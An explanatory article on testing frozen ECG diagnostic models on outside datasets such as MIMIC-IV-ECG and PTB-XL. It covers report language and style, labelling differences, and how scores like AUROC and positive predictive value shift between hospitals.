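# External validation of ECG models on public datasets with different languages and report styles

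## What is external validation of an ECG model without fine-tuning?

External validation tests a finished prediction model on data from a hospital, country or period that was not used to build it. For models that interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs), researchers usually train on one hospital's recordings and then run the model on a public dataset from somewhere else. "Without fine-tuning" means that nobody adapts the model to the new data first. The model is frozen, meaning that its weights, decision thresholds and preprocessing stay the same. Two public datasets that make a natural test pair are MIMIC-IV-ECG, from a Boston hospital with reports in English, and PTB-XL, an older European collection with reports mostly in German. They differ in patients, machines, labelling rules and report language, so a drop in score could come from any of these.

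### Recordings, reports and labels

An ECG records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The standard diagnostic recording has 12 leads, each showing that activity from a different angle. Clinicians call them I, II, III, aVR, aVL, aVF and V1 to V6. *MIMIC-IV-ECG* (Gow, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) contains ten-second recordings with 500 samples per second. A model receives each recording as a table with 12 rows and 5,000 columns.

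The report is the short text that accompanies a recording. A cardiologist may write it, or the ECG machine may print it from built-in rules. According to MIMIC's *machine measurements* data dictionary, the report lines in the Boston data are machine text. One German report in the metadata table of PhysioNet's *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset 1.0.1* reads in full "sinusbradykardie sonst normales ekg", which means a slow heartbeat from the heart's normal pacemaker and an otherwise normal ECG.

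A diagnostic label is a finding written as a code that a program can count. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) uses 71 standard codes, called SCP-ECG statements, and one recording can have several. The German sentence above corresponds to two of them, sinus bradycardia and normal ECG, the latter with a likelihood of 80%.

A label may also depend on information that is not in the trace. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that a radiologist's report can draw on blood tests or other results as well as the image. The same is true of ECG reports. One report in PTB-XL mentions a recent cardioversion and a daily dose of Novodigal, a digitalis drug, and its labels include "digitalis effect". The cardiologist may have seen the effect in the trace anyway, but a model that receives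 only the ten-second signal cannot use the prescription.

### What the models do

Most ECG models are classifiers, which take a recording and return a score for each label. Others write a report from a recording. Generators create a synthetic recording from text such as "atrial fibrillation with rapid ventricular response". Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026), in *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, write that researchers hope to use synthetic ECGs for adding examples of rare diagnoses to training sets, testing other models with gradually distorted signals, and teaching.

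Some classifiers also learn from text. *CODE-II* (2025), which introduces a large ECG dataset, compares its own model with two that other researchers trained on about 800,000 pairs of recordings and reports from the Boston data. Training on such pairs can support zero-shot classification, in which the system turns the recording and a written description of each disease into lists of numbers (embeddings) and picks the disease whose embedding is closest to the recording's.

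### Held-out, external and fine-tuned tests

The easiest way to test a new classifier is internal validation, in which developers set aside some patients from their data source before training and test the classifier on them afterward. Wagner and colleagues designed PTB-XL for this. They divided the recordings into ten folds, kept each patient within one fold, balanced labels, age and sex across folds, and proposed the tenth as the test set. They wanted the test fold to resemble the training folds as closely as possible so that distribution shift would not affect the score.

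A held-out test shows a developer whether the model learned something reproducible or only memorised its training cases. *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3* calls a random split of one cohort methodologically weak, because "no difference in time or place exists other than by chance". Many ECG studies still go no further than testing within one dataset. *Multi-Label 12-Lead ECG Classification on the PTB-XL Dataset* (2026) reports training and testing only on PTB-XL, and acknowledges that noisier recordings from other centres would need a separate validation.

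An external test of a frozen model helps assess whether the model would work elsewhere without changes. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, call this transportability. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* distinguishes between testing in a later period at the same centre, in a different place, and on a different kind of patient, and treats larger differences as a stronger test. Moving from Boston to PTB-XL changes both place and period, since the Boston recordings date from 2008 to 2019 and the PTB-XL recordings from 1989 to 1996.

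A model's score on held-out data from its training source is a poor guide to its score on external data. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) trained four types of classifier on each of five ECG sources separately and compared the within-source performance estimate with the scores on the other four sources. The within-source estimate was too high on average, with one exception.

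Fine-tuning a model on the new dataset changes what its score measures. *CODE-II* describes its PTB-XL evaluation as an external benchmark, but it retrains the whole model on PTB-XL's training data and picks the learning rate on the validation set. This is a sensible test of whether pretraining gives a new hospital a good starting point, especially in the harder variant that uses only 5% or 10% of the training data. The score is not evidence of how well the model worked before retraining, because during retraining the model also learns the new dataset's labelling conventions. Retraining only the last layer has the same effect on a smaller scale, because that layer maps features to labels.

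You can't tell from a paper's terminology alone which test was run. *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis* (2026) reports two results under the heading "external validation". The first is an AUROC (a ranking score, defined below) of 89.6% on PTB-XL, after the authors trained a new final layer there. The second is an AUROC of 85.4% on 1,385 recordings from the Renji Clinical Cohort with no fine-tuning. Only this one is a frozen test. The four-point difference is hard to interpret because both the patients and the protocol changed. "Zero-shot" is also ambiguous. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) uses it for ordinary classifiers trained on PTB-XL and run unchanged on three outside databases, without written disease descriptions.

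A frozen model keeps its decision threshold as well as its weights, so choosing a new threshold on the new data changes the model even if every weight stays the same. Reordering the new dataset's leads to match the order the model expects changes only the input.

### The performance gap

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give the standard definition. Let $X$ be a recording, $Y$ its label, $f$ the model, and $\ell$ a loss, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let $P$ be the distribution of the source data and $Q$ that of the target. The gap is the difference in expected loss:

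$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(X),Y)] - \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

In their example, a model that predicts employment from census data is right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where they trained it, and for 61% in Maryland. The expected loss rises from 0.30 to 0.39, so the gap is 0.09. AUROC compares pairs of recordings and has no loss for a single recording, so its gap is the source score minus the target score.

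Because both terms use the same $f$, a frozen model's gap must come from a difference between $P$ and $Q$, apart from sampling error. Cai and colleagues divide the gap into a part due to differences in $X$ and a part due to differences in how $Y$ relates to $X$, as does *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025).

### Kinds of shift

Castro and colleagues classify such differences by which part of the process that produced the data has changed. They developed the scheme for medical images, but it applies fairly easily to ECGs.

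**Different recordings or patients.** The Boston files store lead aVF before aVL. According to ECGBench's *mimic iv ecg*, a page of software documentation, every other 12-lead dataset in that library stores aVL first. A model that identifies leads by position would therefore swap the two without raising an error. Patients also differ. In the data that Leinonen and colleagues assembled, the mean age is about 50 at one Chinese source and 63 at another.

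A model can score lower on new patients even when what it learned still holds. Van Calster and colleagues cite an external validation of 104 cardiovascular risk models in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Adjusting for patient characteristics raised the median to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from the new patients being more alike and therefore harder to rank.

**Different disease frequency.** Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, appears in 22.5% of recordings from one of those Chinese sources (1,374 of 6,110) and 2.9% of recordings from the other (675 of 23,274). *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* notes that such differences particularly affect a model's predicted probabilities but are easy to correct for in simple linear models.

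Some records in PTB-XL had identical raw waveforms, but annotators treated them as independent samples and sometimes labelled them differently. The change log in PhysioNet's *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset 1.0.3* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2022) lists 36 groups of these duplicates. In 16 of the groups, the labels disagreed and the curators had to derive a consensus. In one pair, one copy was labelled "normal ECG" at 100% and the other was labelled with premature beats and possible ST changes. The consensus kept only the sinus rhythm label.

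Thirty-six groups are too few to estimate an error rate, and the disagreement here is within one dataset. Disagreement becomes a shift between datasets when it is systematic, as when annotators at one hospital regularly code a finding that annotators at another leave out. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for that except relabelling some of the data.

### Reading the scores

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a model flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged recordings that really are cases, and it depends on the disease frequency $\pi$ as well as on the other two:

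$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sens}\cdot\pi}{\text{sens}\cdot\pi + (1-\text{spec})(1-\pi)}$$

If a model detects atrial fibrillation with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 72% of its alarms are correct in a dataset where the frequency of atrial fibrillation is 22.5%. In a dataset where the frequency is 2.9%, only 21% of the same model's alarms are correct.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC requires no threshold, and a difference in disease frequency alone does not change it. For datasets with many labels, Wagner and colleagues recommend the macro average, which weights every label equally so that common findings do not outweigh rare ones.

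AUROC doesn't depend on a decision threshold, so models with similar AUROCs can classify different shares of their inputs as positive. In *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, two models had AUROCs of 0.952 and 0.932 for atrial fibrillation on long-term recordings, but one classified 34.1% of its inputs as fibrillation and the other 22.9%.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the recordings to which a model assigns a 20% risk should turn out positive. Van Calster and colleagues find that calibration usually worsens more than ranking when a model is used in a new setting. They give the example of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, in British and Irish data from 2001 to 2011. Its AUROC, which measures ranking, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic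 decline. But by the end of the period, its average predicted mortality was 7.6%, while 2.8% of patients died.

### Where the report text comes in

Report text can enter a test at four points, and a foreign language matters differently at each.

Labels can come from the text of the report. In PTB-XL, a report that heart muscle damage is "nicht auszuschliessen" (cannot be excluded) appears with an infarction code that has a likelihood of 15%. The conversion from text to codes is not perfectly consistent. Two recordings have the same report, "sinusrhythmus periphere niederspannung" (sinus rhythm with low voltage in the limb leads), but only one has the code for low voltage.

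The text can also be model input. A generator needs a prompt, and if its text encoder was trained on English reports, a German prompt may produce a poor embedding. The tester can avoid this by translating the prompt into English or writing one in English from the codes, but then the test no longer covers German input. In zero-shot classification, the tester writes the disease descriptions, so the language of the hospital's reports need not affect the test.

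For a report-writing model, the hospital's text is the reference answer. Suppose the model produces "sinus bradycardia, otherwise normal ECG" for the recording quoted earlier. The diagnosis is right, but the output shares no whole word with "sinusbradykardie sonst normales ekg", so a score based on matching words would be zero.

Finally, text can affect the evaluation through the scoring model. Researchers often judge a generated ECG by its CLIP score, which is the similarity between the ECG and its prompt as computed by a separate model. If that model's text encoder handles German badly because of the language it was trained on, the score falls even when the generated ECG is good.

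A classifier that takes only the signal is exposed to just the first of these. Its output $f(x)$ depends only on the recording $x$, and its score depends only on $f(x)$ and the label $y$. Translating every report in the target dataset into English, without changing the recordings or labels, would not change the score. If such a classifier does worse on PTB-XL than in Boston, the German language can be responsible only to the extent that it altered the labels, for instance because someone searched German reports for English keywords. PTB-XL comes with its codes already assigned, so a tester doesn't need to search the reports.

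## How do the public ECG datasets differ in language and report style?

ECG machines generated all the report text that comes with MIMIC-IV-ECG, and it is in English. PTB-XL's report text is about 71% German and 28% English, and cardiologists wrote about two thirds of the reports. Researchers also often use three public datasets from China and Brazil for external validation, but these have diagnostic labels and no report text.

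### PTB-XL

The PTB-XL recordings come from machines made by Schiller. Wagner and colleagues count 11 device types at 51 sites. They replaced the site names with codes, so users can tell sites apart without knowing their locations. The Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, Germany's national metrology institute, acquired the data from Schiller and curated it over many years before releasing it.

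The machines sampled each lead at 400 Hz, and the curators resampled the signals to 500 Hz. This raised the number of values in a ten-second lead from 4,000 to 5,000, the same as in a Boston recording, but added no information. A signal sampled at 400 Hz can represent frequencies up to 200 Hz, while one sampled at 500 Hz can represent frequencies up to 250 Hz. Most of what a cardiologist reads lies well below 200 Hz, so the difference is probably minor, although a neural network could still detect it.

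Two sets of counts are in use. The first release had 21,837 recordings from 18,885 patients, and version 1.0.3 has 21,799 recordings from 18,869 patients. The 38 removed recordings were surplus copies from the duplicate groups described in the previous section. Where they could, the curators deleted the copy in the validation or test fold, so that people could still fairly test models trained on an older version. Papers sometimes mix the two sets, as when *ECGTwin* (2025), which introduces an ECG generator, gives the new number of recordings with the old number of patients. A difference of less than 0.2% will hardly change a score, and the count is mainly useful for telling which version a study used.

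The reports are 70.89% German, 27.9% English and 1.21% Swedish, which is roughly 15,500, 6,100 and 260 reports in the first release. A cardiologist wrote the initial report for 67.13% of the recordings, and the ECG device generated it for 31.2%. The remaining 1.67% had no initial report.

It is less clear how many of the machine reports a human checked. Wagner and colleagues could confirm a check for 4.45% of all recordings, and they have incomplete information for another 26.75%. A second cardiologist reviewed a large part of the dataset, but only to check the first annotation, not to annotate independently, and nobody recorded precisely which recordings were reviewed. The curators therefore consider it reasonable to claim only a single human validation, even though two cardiologists looked at most of the recordings.

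### Language, period and authorship in PTB-XL

Comparing a model's scores on PTB-XL recordings with German and English reports would not isolate the effect of language, because the mix of languages changed between 1989 and 1996. Wagner and colleagues note that the early reports are mostly in English and that the share of automated reports rises towards the end. The English group therefore leans towards early recordings with reports by cardiologists, while the German group has more late recordings with machine-generated reports. If a model scored differently on the two groups, the cause could be the language, the source of the report, or anything else that changed over those years. For example, staff entered height and weight more often in the early years.

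The curators' method of identifying machine reports ties authorship even more closely to language. They flagged a report as machine-made if it ended in "unbestätigter Bericht", German for "unconfirmed report". Reports with this ending are presumably in German throughout. If so, machines wrote about 44% of the German reports (31.2 of 70.89 percentage points), and none of the English reports has the flag. The curators would have counted an English machine report without the German phrase as a cardiologist's report.

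Fold ten, the recommended test fold, probably has a different language mix from the dataset as a whole, and its share of English reports may be noticeably higher than the published 27.9%. Wagner and colleagues put patients in folds nine and ten only if a human had certainly checked all their recordings. This rule excludes the 26.3% of recordings without a confirmed check, all of which have machine reports. If those reports are all German, about 38% of the remaining recordings have English reports (27.9 divided by 73.7). The curators did not take language into account when they balanced the folds.

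None of the 28 columns in the metadata table gives the language of the report, so anyone who wants to separate the languages has to sort the reports themselves. The table gives the site, the device and the machine-report flag, so a tester could compare German and English reports from the same site and device. The recording period is harder to hold constant because the curators shifted each patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy.

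### MIMIC-IV-ECG

Lewis, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *MS-ECG-FM*, count 800,035 recordings from 161,352 patients in the Boston dataset, making it about 37 times as large as PTB-XL. All the recordings come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, including its emergency department, wards, intensive care units and outpatient centres. Gow and colleagues name Burdick/Spacelabs, Philips and General Electric among the manufacturers of the machines, and do not mention Schiller. They held back about 5% of the available recordings as a hidden test set for future competitions.

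The two patient groups differ, which affects what the reports contain. About 55% of the Boston recordings overlap with a hospital admission and 25% with an emergency department visit. PTB-XL has an unusually large share of healthy people for a clinical dataset, and 9,514 of its 21,799 recordings (44%) have the label "normal ECG".

A Boston machine report is a list of separate statements. The data table has 18 columns for them, and some rows have empty columns between the filled ones. The table identifies the cart that made each recording but not the cart's manufacturer, so a user cannot easily tell whose software produced a given phrase.

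Researchers who need one text per recording usually join the statements. Pham, Saeed and Ma (2025) did this in *Boosting Masked ECG-Text Auto-Encoders as Discriminative Learners*, and also lowercased the text and removed the punctuation. Of the nearly 800,000 Boston reports, only about 180,000 were unique, and more than 100,000 (at least one in eight) consisted only of the words "sinus rhythm normal ecg".

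Cardiologists also read most of the Boston recordings, but their reports are not part of MIMIC-IV-ECG. Gow and colleagues removed the free text before publication and left identifiers that link each recording to a report in a separate collection of clinical notes. Lewis and colleagues used both kinds of report and tabulated them:

| | Machine reports | Cardiologist reports |
|---|---|---|
| Before cleaning | 800,035 | 623,566 |
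| After cleaning | 800,034 | 490,780 |
| Median length | 17 tokens | 33 tokens |
| Maximum length | 125 tokens | 256 tokens |

The lengths are in tokens, the fragments into which a language model splits text. A long medical word can take several tokens, so a 17-token report usually has fewer than 17 words. Judging by the table, a typical cardiologist report is about twice as long as a typical machine report. Comparing these figures with a token count for PTB-XL could be misleading, because a tokeniser built mainly for English tends to break German compound words into more pieces.

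Lewis and colleagues removed about 21% of the cardiologist reports because they had no informative text, such as notes saying only that the ordering physician had interpreted the ECG. That left usable cardiologist text for 61% of the recordings. This text is not always independent of the machine report, since a cardiologist may refer to it when writing.

Few models have been trained on the cardiologists' wording. Lewis and colleagues surveyed prominent ECG foundation models (models pretrained on large collections for later reuse) from 2024 and 2025, and found that none of those trained on MIMIC-IV-ECG used clinical notes beyond the machine reports. If such a model is described as trained on Boston's ECG reports, those reports are almost always short machine statements.

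### The same finding in both datasets

The two German reports quoted in the previous section would read much like Boston reports if translated word for word. They have nearly the same style, with a few short findings in a row and no verbs. The most common Boston report is "sinus rhythm normal ecg". One of the German reports, for a patient with a slow heartbeat, ends in "sonst normales ekg", or "otherwise normal ECG", and the other is "sinusrhythmus periphere niederspannung".

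PTB-XL's English reports can differ more from Boston's style than its German reports do. *Teach Multimodal LLMs to Comprehend Electrocardiographic Images* (2024) prints an English one that reads like a short letter. After sinus rhythm, it reports that "T waves are low or flat in V3, V4, V5", with a slight inversion in V2. It describes the changes as non-specific but consistent with poor blood supply to the heart muscle, and their age as uncertain. If this is the original wording and not a translation, the vocabulary would be common in the training data of a Boston-trained text model, but the sentences would be unusual. A handful of examples cannot establish how common each style is, but they show that language and style don't have to change together.

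Some German phrases are also hard to translate word for word. Wagner and colleagues used a list of key phrases to convert reports into SCP-ECG statements, including "Verdacht auf" (suspicion of) and "Zustand nach" (literally "condition after"). German doctors use "Zustand nach" as English-speaking doctors use "status post", for something in the patient's past. A literal translation of "Zustand nach Infarkt" could make it unclear to a reader or a text encoder whether the infarction is old or current.

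The PTB-XL report field also contains text that is not a finding. Flagged machine reports end in the "unconfirmed" phrase. Where a second cardiologist disagreed with the first, the curators added the second opinion to the same field after the word "Edit:". Only 0.62% of recordings have a second opinion, but a program that reads the field as one report gets two conflicting readings for those recordings.

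The PTB-XL+ supplement adds machine interpretations of the same recordings. According to *ECG-image-database* (Reyna, Weigle and colleagues, 2026), it includes automatic diagnostic statements from several programs, among them General Electric's Marquette 12SL. General Electric also made some of the Boston machines, so a tester could probably obtain statements closer to Boston's than the original PTB-XL reports are, without changing the recordings.

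### Datasets with labels only

CPSC2018, from a 2018 Chinese competition, has 6,877 twelve-lead recordings. *ETP* (2023), a paper on training with paired ECGs and text, describes them as 6 to 60 seconds long. Each recording belongs to one or more of nine categories. A model that expects ten-second inputs needs longer recordings cut and shorter ones padded.

Chapman-Shaoxing-Ningbo (CSN) comes from Shaoxing People's Hospital and Ningbo First Hospital in China. ECGBench lists 45,152 recordings, but benchmark papers usually give 23,026 because, according to Lewis and colleagues, the lower figure excludes recordings without labels. A model "tested on CSN" has therefore often been tested on only about half of the dataset.

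The Brazilian CODE test set is much smaller, with 827 recordings and six abnormalities, but it was labeled unusually carefully. Two cardiologists diagnosed each recording, and a third decided when they disagreed. According to the appendix of Pham and colleagues' paper, these cardiologists supplied the reference diagnoses, although the main text describes residents and medical students as the annotators. In the results, the residents and students are compared with the model. The recordings last 7 or 10 seconds and were sampled at 400 Hz, so Pham and colleagues had to resample them to 500 Hz. PTB-XL's curators had already done this for their dataset.

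| Dataset | Origin | Recordings | Signal | Report text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV-ECG | Boston, 2008–2019 | 800,035 | 10 s, 500 Hz | English machine statements; cardiologist reports held separately |
| PTB-XL | 51 unnamed sites, 1989–1996 | 21,799 (first release: 21,837) | 10 s, 400 Hz resampled to 500 Hz | 71% German, 28% English, 1% Swedish; about two thirds by cardiologists |
| CPSC2018 | China | 6,877 | 6–60 s, 500 Hz | None |
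| CSN | Shaoxing and Ningbo, China | 45,152 (23,026 in most benchmarks) | 10 s, 500 Hz | None |
| CODE test set | Brazil | 827 | 7 or 10 s, 400 Hz | None |

Without reports, the last three datasets cannot show how a model copes with Chinese or Portuguese clinical text.

### How papers describe PTB-XL's reports

Published descriptions of PTB-XL's reports contradict each other and often the dataset's own documentation. *Frozen Language Model Helps ECG Zero-Shot Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) states that the reports "are generated by the machine" and contain no final diagnosis, though it gives the correct split between German, English and Swedish. *ETP* has an almost identical passage, with "the standard protocol" in place of "the machine". In fact, cardiologists wrote most of the reports, and many contain diagnoses, since the curators derived the diagnostic codes from the reports.

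Part of the confusion may come from Wagner and colleagues, whose metadata overview describes the report column as the "ECG report from diagnosing cardiologist". This overstates the cardiologists' role, because devices generated nearly a third of the initial reports. The exact shares appear only in the paper's methods section.

Papers also differ in how they describe the reports' language. *ECGTwin* describes each report as either English or German, which omits only the small Swedish share. *Time Series, Vision, and Language* (2026), a study of how well models match signals, images and text, first calls the reports primarily German, then says they "remain in German" because the researchers used them verbatim. However, more than a quarter of the verbatim reports would have been in English.

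That study treats PTB-XL as a companion to MIMIC-IV-ECG that allows "holding the signal structure constant while varying linguistic properties". The signals have the same format, but the datasets differ in patients, machines, period and the kind of author who wrote the reports, and the text that is supposed to represent German is partly English. A difference between results on the two datasets therefore does not measure the effect of language.

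## How do diagnostic models score on another hospital's recordings?

Classifiers trained at one hospital usually rank another hospital's recordings almost as well as the training hospital's for common rhythm and conduction disorders. They do worse on myocardial infarction (heart attack) and, on PTB-XL, also on enlarged heart chambers and some rarer rhythms. Even when AUROC, which measures ranking, barely changes, a classifier using a decision threshold chosen at the training hospital can miss 40% of the cases elsewhere.

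### From Brazil to PTB-XL

Sangha, Mortazavi and colleagues (2022) ran an early large test of this kind in *Automated multilabel diagnosis on electrocardiographic images and signals*. They trained two models on 90% of a set of 2.2 million recordings from the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. One model reads the signal, and the other reads a picture of the printed ECG, because many clinics only have paper.

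Both models score atrial fibrillation, sinus bradycardia, sinus tachycardia, right and left bundle branch block, and first-degree atrioventricular (AV) block. Sinus tachycardia is a fast heartbeat from the normal pacemaker. In right or left bundle branch block, the electrical impulse reaches one of the heart's lower chambers (the ventricles) late. In first-degree AV block, the impulse takes too long to get from the upper chambers (the atria) to the ventricles.

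The image model's results on held-out Brazilian recordings and on PTB-XL were:

| Condition | AUROC, Brazil | AUROC, PTB-XL | Sensitivity, Brazil | Sensitivity, PTB-XL | PPV, Brazil | PPV, PTB-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.994 | 0.993 | 83% | 90% | 78% | 90% |
| Left bundle branch block | 0.997 | 0.997 | 85% | 90% | 77% | 82% |
| Right bundle branch block | 0.994 | 0.996 | 88% | 94% | 75% | 71% |
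| Sinus tachycardia | 0.994 | 0.991 | 86% | 84% | 65% | 76% |
| Sinus bradycardia | 0.991 | 0.954 | 82% | 64% | 54% | 67% |
| First-degree AV block | 0.982 | 0.946 | 61% | 57% | 50% | 46% |

The average AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.981 for the image model and from 0.981 to 0.958 for the signal model. The image model's AUROC barely changed for four conditions but fell by almost 0.04 for both sinus bradycardia and first-degree block. The signal model did much worse on first-degree block, with an AUROC of 0.862 on PTB-XL and a PPV of 19%. An ECG image contains no information that the signal lacks, so the image model's advantage presumably comes from its network or its training.

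Sangha and colleagues chose cut-offs for the Brazilian test set that maximised F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV. They do not specify in their results section whether they kept those cut-offs for PTB-XL. If they chose new ones, the sensitivities and PPVs in the PTB-XL columns, but not the AUROCs, are more favourable than they would have been with the original cut-offs.

The image model's score on recordings from its own source also depended on who labeled them. The labels in the large Brazilian test set came from routine care, usually from a single clinician. On the CODE test set, whose labels were checked by cardiologists, the average AUROC rose to 0.997, and the AUROC for first-degree block rose from 0.982 to 0.995. So some of the model's apparent mistakes on the first set were probably errors in the labels.

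### Disease frequency and predictive value

More than half of the image model's positive results for first-degree block on PTB-XL were false, but positive predictive value (PPV) depends on how common the condition is as well as on the model. The table below keeps sensitivity at 57.3% and specificity at 97.4%, the image model's values on PTB-XL, and changes only the condition's frequency. The frequencies for PTB-XL and CPSC2018 come from counts in *CardioLoom* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026).

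| Per 10,000 recordings | Cases | Cases flagged | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency as in Brazil (1.55%) | 155 | 89 | 256 | 26% |
| Frequency as in PTB-XL (3.64%) | 364 | 209 | 251 | 45% |
| Frequency as in CPSC2018 (10.5%) | 1,050 | 602 | 233 | 72% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because most recordings are non-cases in all three rows. The number of true alarms rises almost sevenfold.

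A higher disease frequency can also hide a real decline in performance. For first-degree block, the share of non-cases that the image model flagged rose from 1.0% in Brazil to 2.6% on PTB-XL, but PPV fell only from 50% to 46%. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their Brazilian values, the higher frequency in PTB-XL would have raised PPV to about 70%, which is the fair comparison for the observed 46%. For atrial fibrillation, the false-alarm rate doubled from 0.4% to 0.8%, but PPV still rose from 78% to 90%.

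The same caution applies to AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which many recent papers prefer to AUROC. The curve plots PPV against sensitivity as the threshold changes. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the condition's frequency, so the score tends to rise when the condition is more common. The image model's average AUPRC rose from 0.725 to 0.776 on PTB-XL, while its average AUROC fell.

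### From Montreal to eleven other datasets

Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation*, tested two models on far more data. They trained both to recognise 77 conditions, using about a million labelled recordings from the Montreal Heart Institute. DeepECG-SL learned only from these, while DeepECG-SSL first learned general features from 1.9 million recordings without labels. They set each condition's threshold on Montreal validation data and applied it to every other dataset.

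| Test data | Recordings | AUROC, DeepECG-SL | AUROC, DeepECG-SSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, held out | 287,039 | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| Four public datasets | 373,865 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| Seven other health centres | 507,538 | 0.983 | 0.983 |

The public datasets are PTB-XL, MIMIC-IV-ECG, the UK Biobank and the Canadian Longitudinal Study on Aging. Most of the seven health centres are in the United States. The Montreal data include French reports, but the models take only the ECG signal as input.

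These averages are less impressive than they look because they are micro-averages. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues pooled the scores for all 77 conditions into one list and computed a single AUROC. A model can raise this AUROC just by outputting higher scores for more common conditions. Suppose there are only two conditions, one present in 50% of recordings and the other in 1%. A model that always outputs 0.5 for the first and 0.01 for the second, whatever the ECG shows, would get a micro-averaged AUROC of 0.82, even though its AUROC for each condition separately would be 0.5.

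The results for individual groups of conditions vary more. AUROC stayed above 0.96 for conduction disorders and above 0.92 for rhythm disorders and enlarged chambers. For infarction and ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart muscle), DeepECG-SL's AUROC fell from 0.984 in Montreal to 0.954 at the other health centres and 0.867 on the public datasets. DeepECG-SSL's fell almost identically, so the extra unlabelled data did not help here. Of the 77 diagnoses, 76% kept an AUROC above 0.90 and about 18 did not.

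Labelling may explain why scores were higher on the health centres' recordings than on the public datasets. The team labelled the recordings from all seven centres by running its own text classifier on their reports, so the labels already used Montreal's categories. PTB-XL came with its own annotations, which the team had to convert to those categories.

MIMIC-IV-ECG was not a fully external test for DeepECG-SSL either, because the model's unlabelled training data included 70% of that dataset. The test used the other 30%, from different patients. The overlap probably made little difference to the headline result, since DeepECG-SL was trained without any Boston recordings and scored within 0.001 of DeepECG-SSL on the public datasets.

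Cleaning the outside recordings had a much larger effect. Before running the models, the team filtered out slow drift and electrical interference and rescaled the voltages to match Montreal's. This raised AUROC from 0.828 to 0.995 on the Canadian ageing study and from 0.813 to 0.988 on the UK Biobank. The procedure uses no labels, but it adjusts to properties of the new recordings, so the test is slightly easier than using the raw recordings. The improvement also suggests that some published performance gaps are due more to signal processing than to medical differences.

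Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues also compared their two DeepECG models with ECG-FM and ECGFounder, which they first fine-tuned on Montreal data, at predicting who would develop atrial fibrillation within five years. All four models scored between 0.73 and 0.74 in Montreal, too close for a hospital to choose between them on those scores. On the Boston recordings, the DeepECG models scored 0.715 and 0.711, while the other two fell to 0.62 and 0.573.

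### From Shanghai to seven ECG collections

Yu and colleagues published results for each condition at fixed thresholds, which makes failures much easier to see. They first trained their model, CardioLoom, to match 2.8 million recordings from Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai with the accompanying reports, which they had translated into English with help from GPT-4o. They then trained it to recognise 45 ECG diagnoses, using labelled recordings from other patients at the hospital. The resulting classifier needs only the ECG signal as input. For each diagnosis, they chose the threshold that gave the best F1 in Shanghai and used it unchanged on seven outside ECG collections. They used two other outside cohorts to test whether the model could predict ultrasound findings.

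CardioLoom's mean AUPRC was 0.624 at its home hospital in Shanghai and 0.616 at an affiliated hospital in Xiamen that uses the same diagnostic terms. It was 0.412 on PTB-XL and 0.293 on MIMIC-IV-ECG. These means cover different sets of conditions with different frequencies, so they give only a rough idea of the gap. Comparing models on the same dataset is safer. CardioLoom beat an identical network without pretraining by 0.075 in Shanghai but by only 0.011 on PTB-XL, so most of the benefit of pretraining did not carry over.

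The next table gives some of the per-condition results. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-cases that the model flags.

| Condition | AUROC, Shanghai | AUROC, PTB-XL | Sensitivity, Shanghai | Sensitivity, PTB-XL | False-alarm rate, Shanghai | False-alarm rate, PTB-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular premature beats | 0.993 | 0.990 | 94% | 95% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Sinus tachycardia | 0.998 | 0.988 | 94% | 91% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
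| Atrial flutter | 0.996 | 0.987 | 81% | 89% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.995 | 0.981 | 92% | 60% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Atrial premature beats | 0.992 | 0.975 | 88% | 85% | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| Sinus bradycardia | 0.997 | 0.948 | 95% | 97% | 0.8% | 15.3% |
| Sinus arrhythmia | 0.979 | 0.883 | 63% | 50% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Infarction | 0.988 | 0.855 | 50% | 2.5% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

Atrial fibrillation is the clearest case of good ranking with a bad threshold. The model had an AUROC of 0.981 on PTB-XL but missed about 600 of the 1,514 cases. With the sensitivity it had in Shanghai, it would have missed about 130. Its scores for true cases were evidently lower on the new data, and many fell below the threshold. A hospital could avoid many of these misses by lowering the threshold, but it would need its own labelled recordings to know how far.

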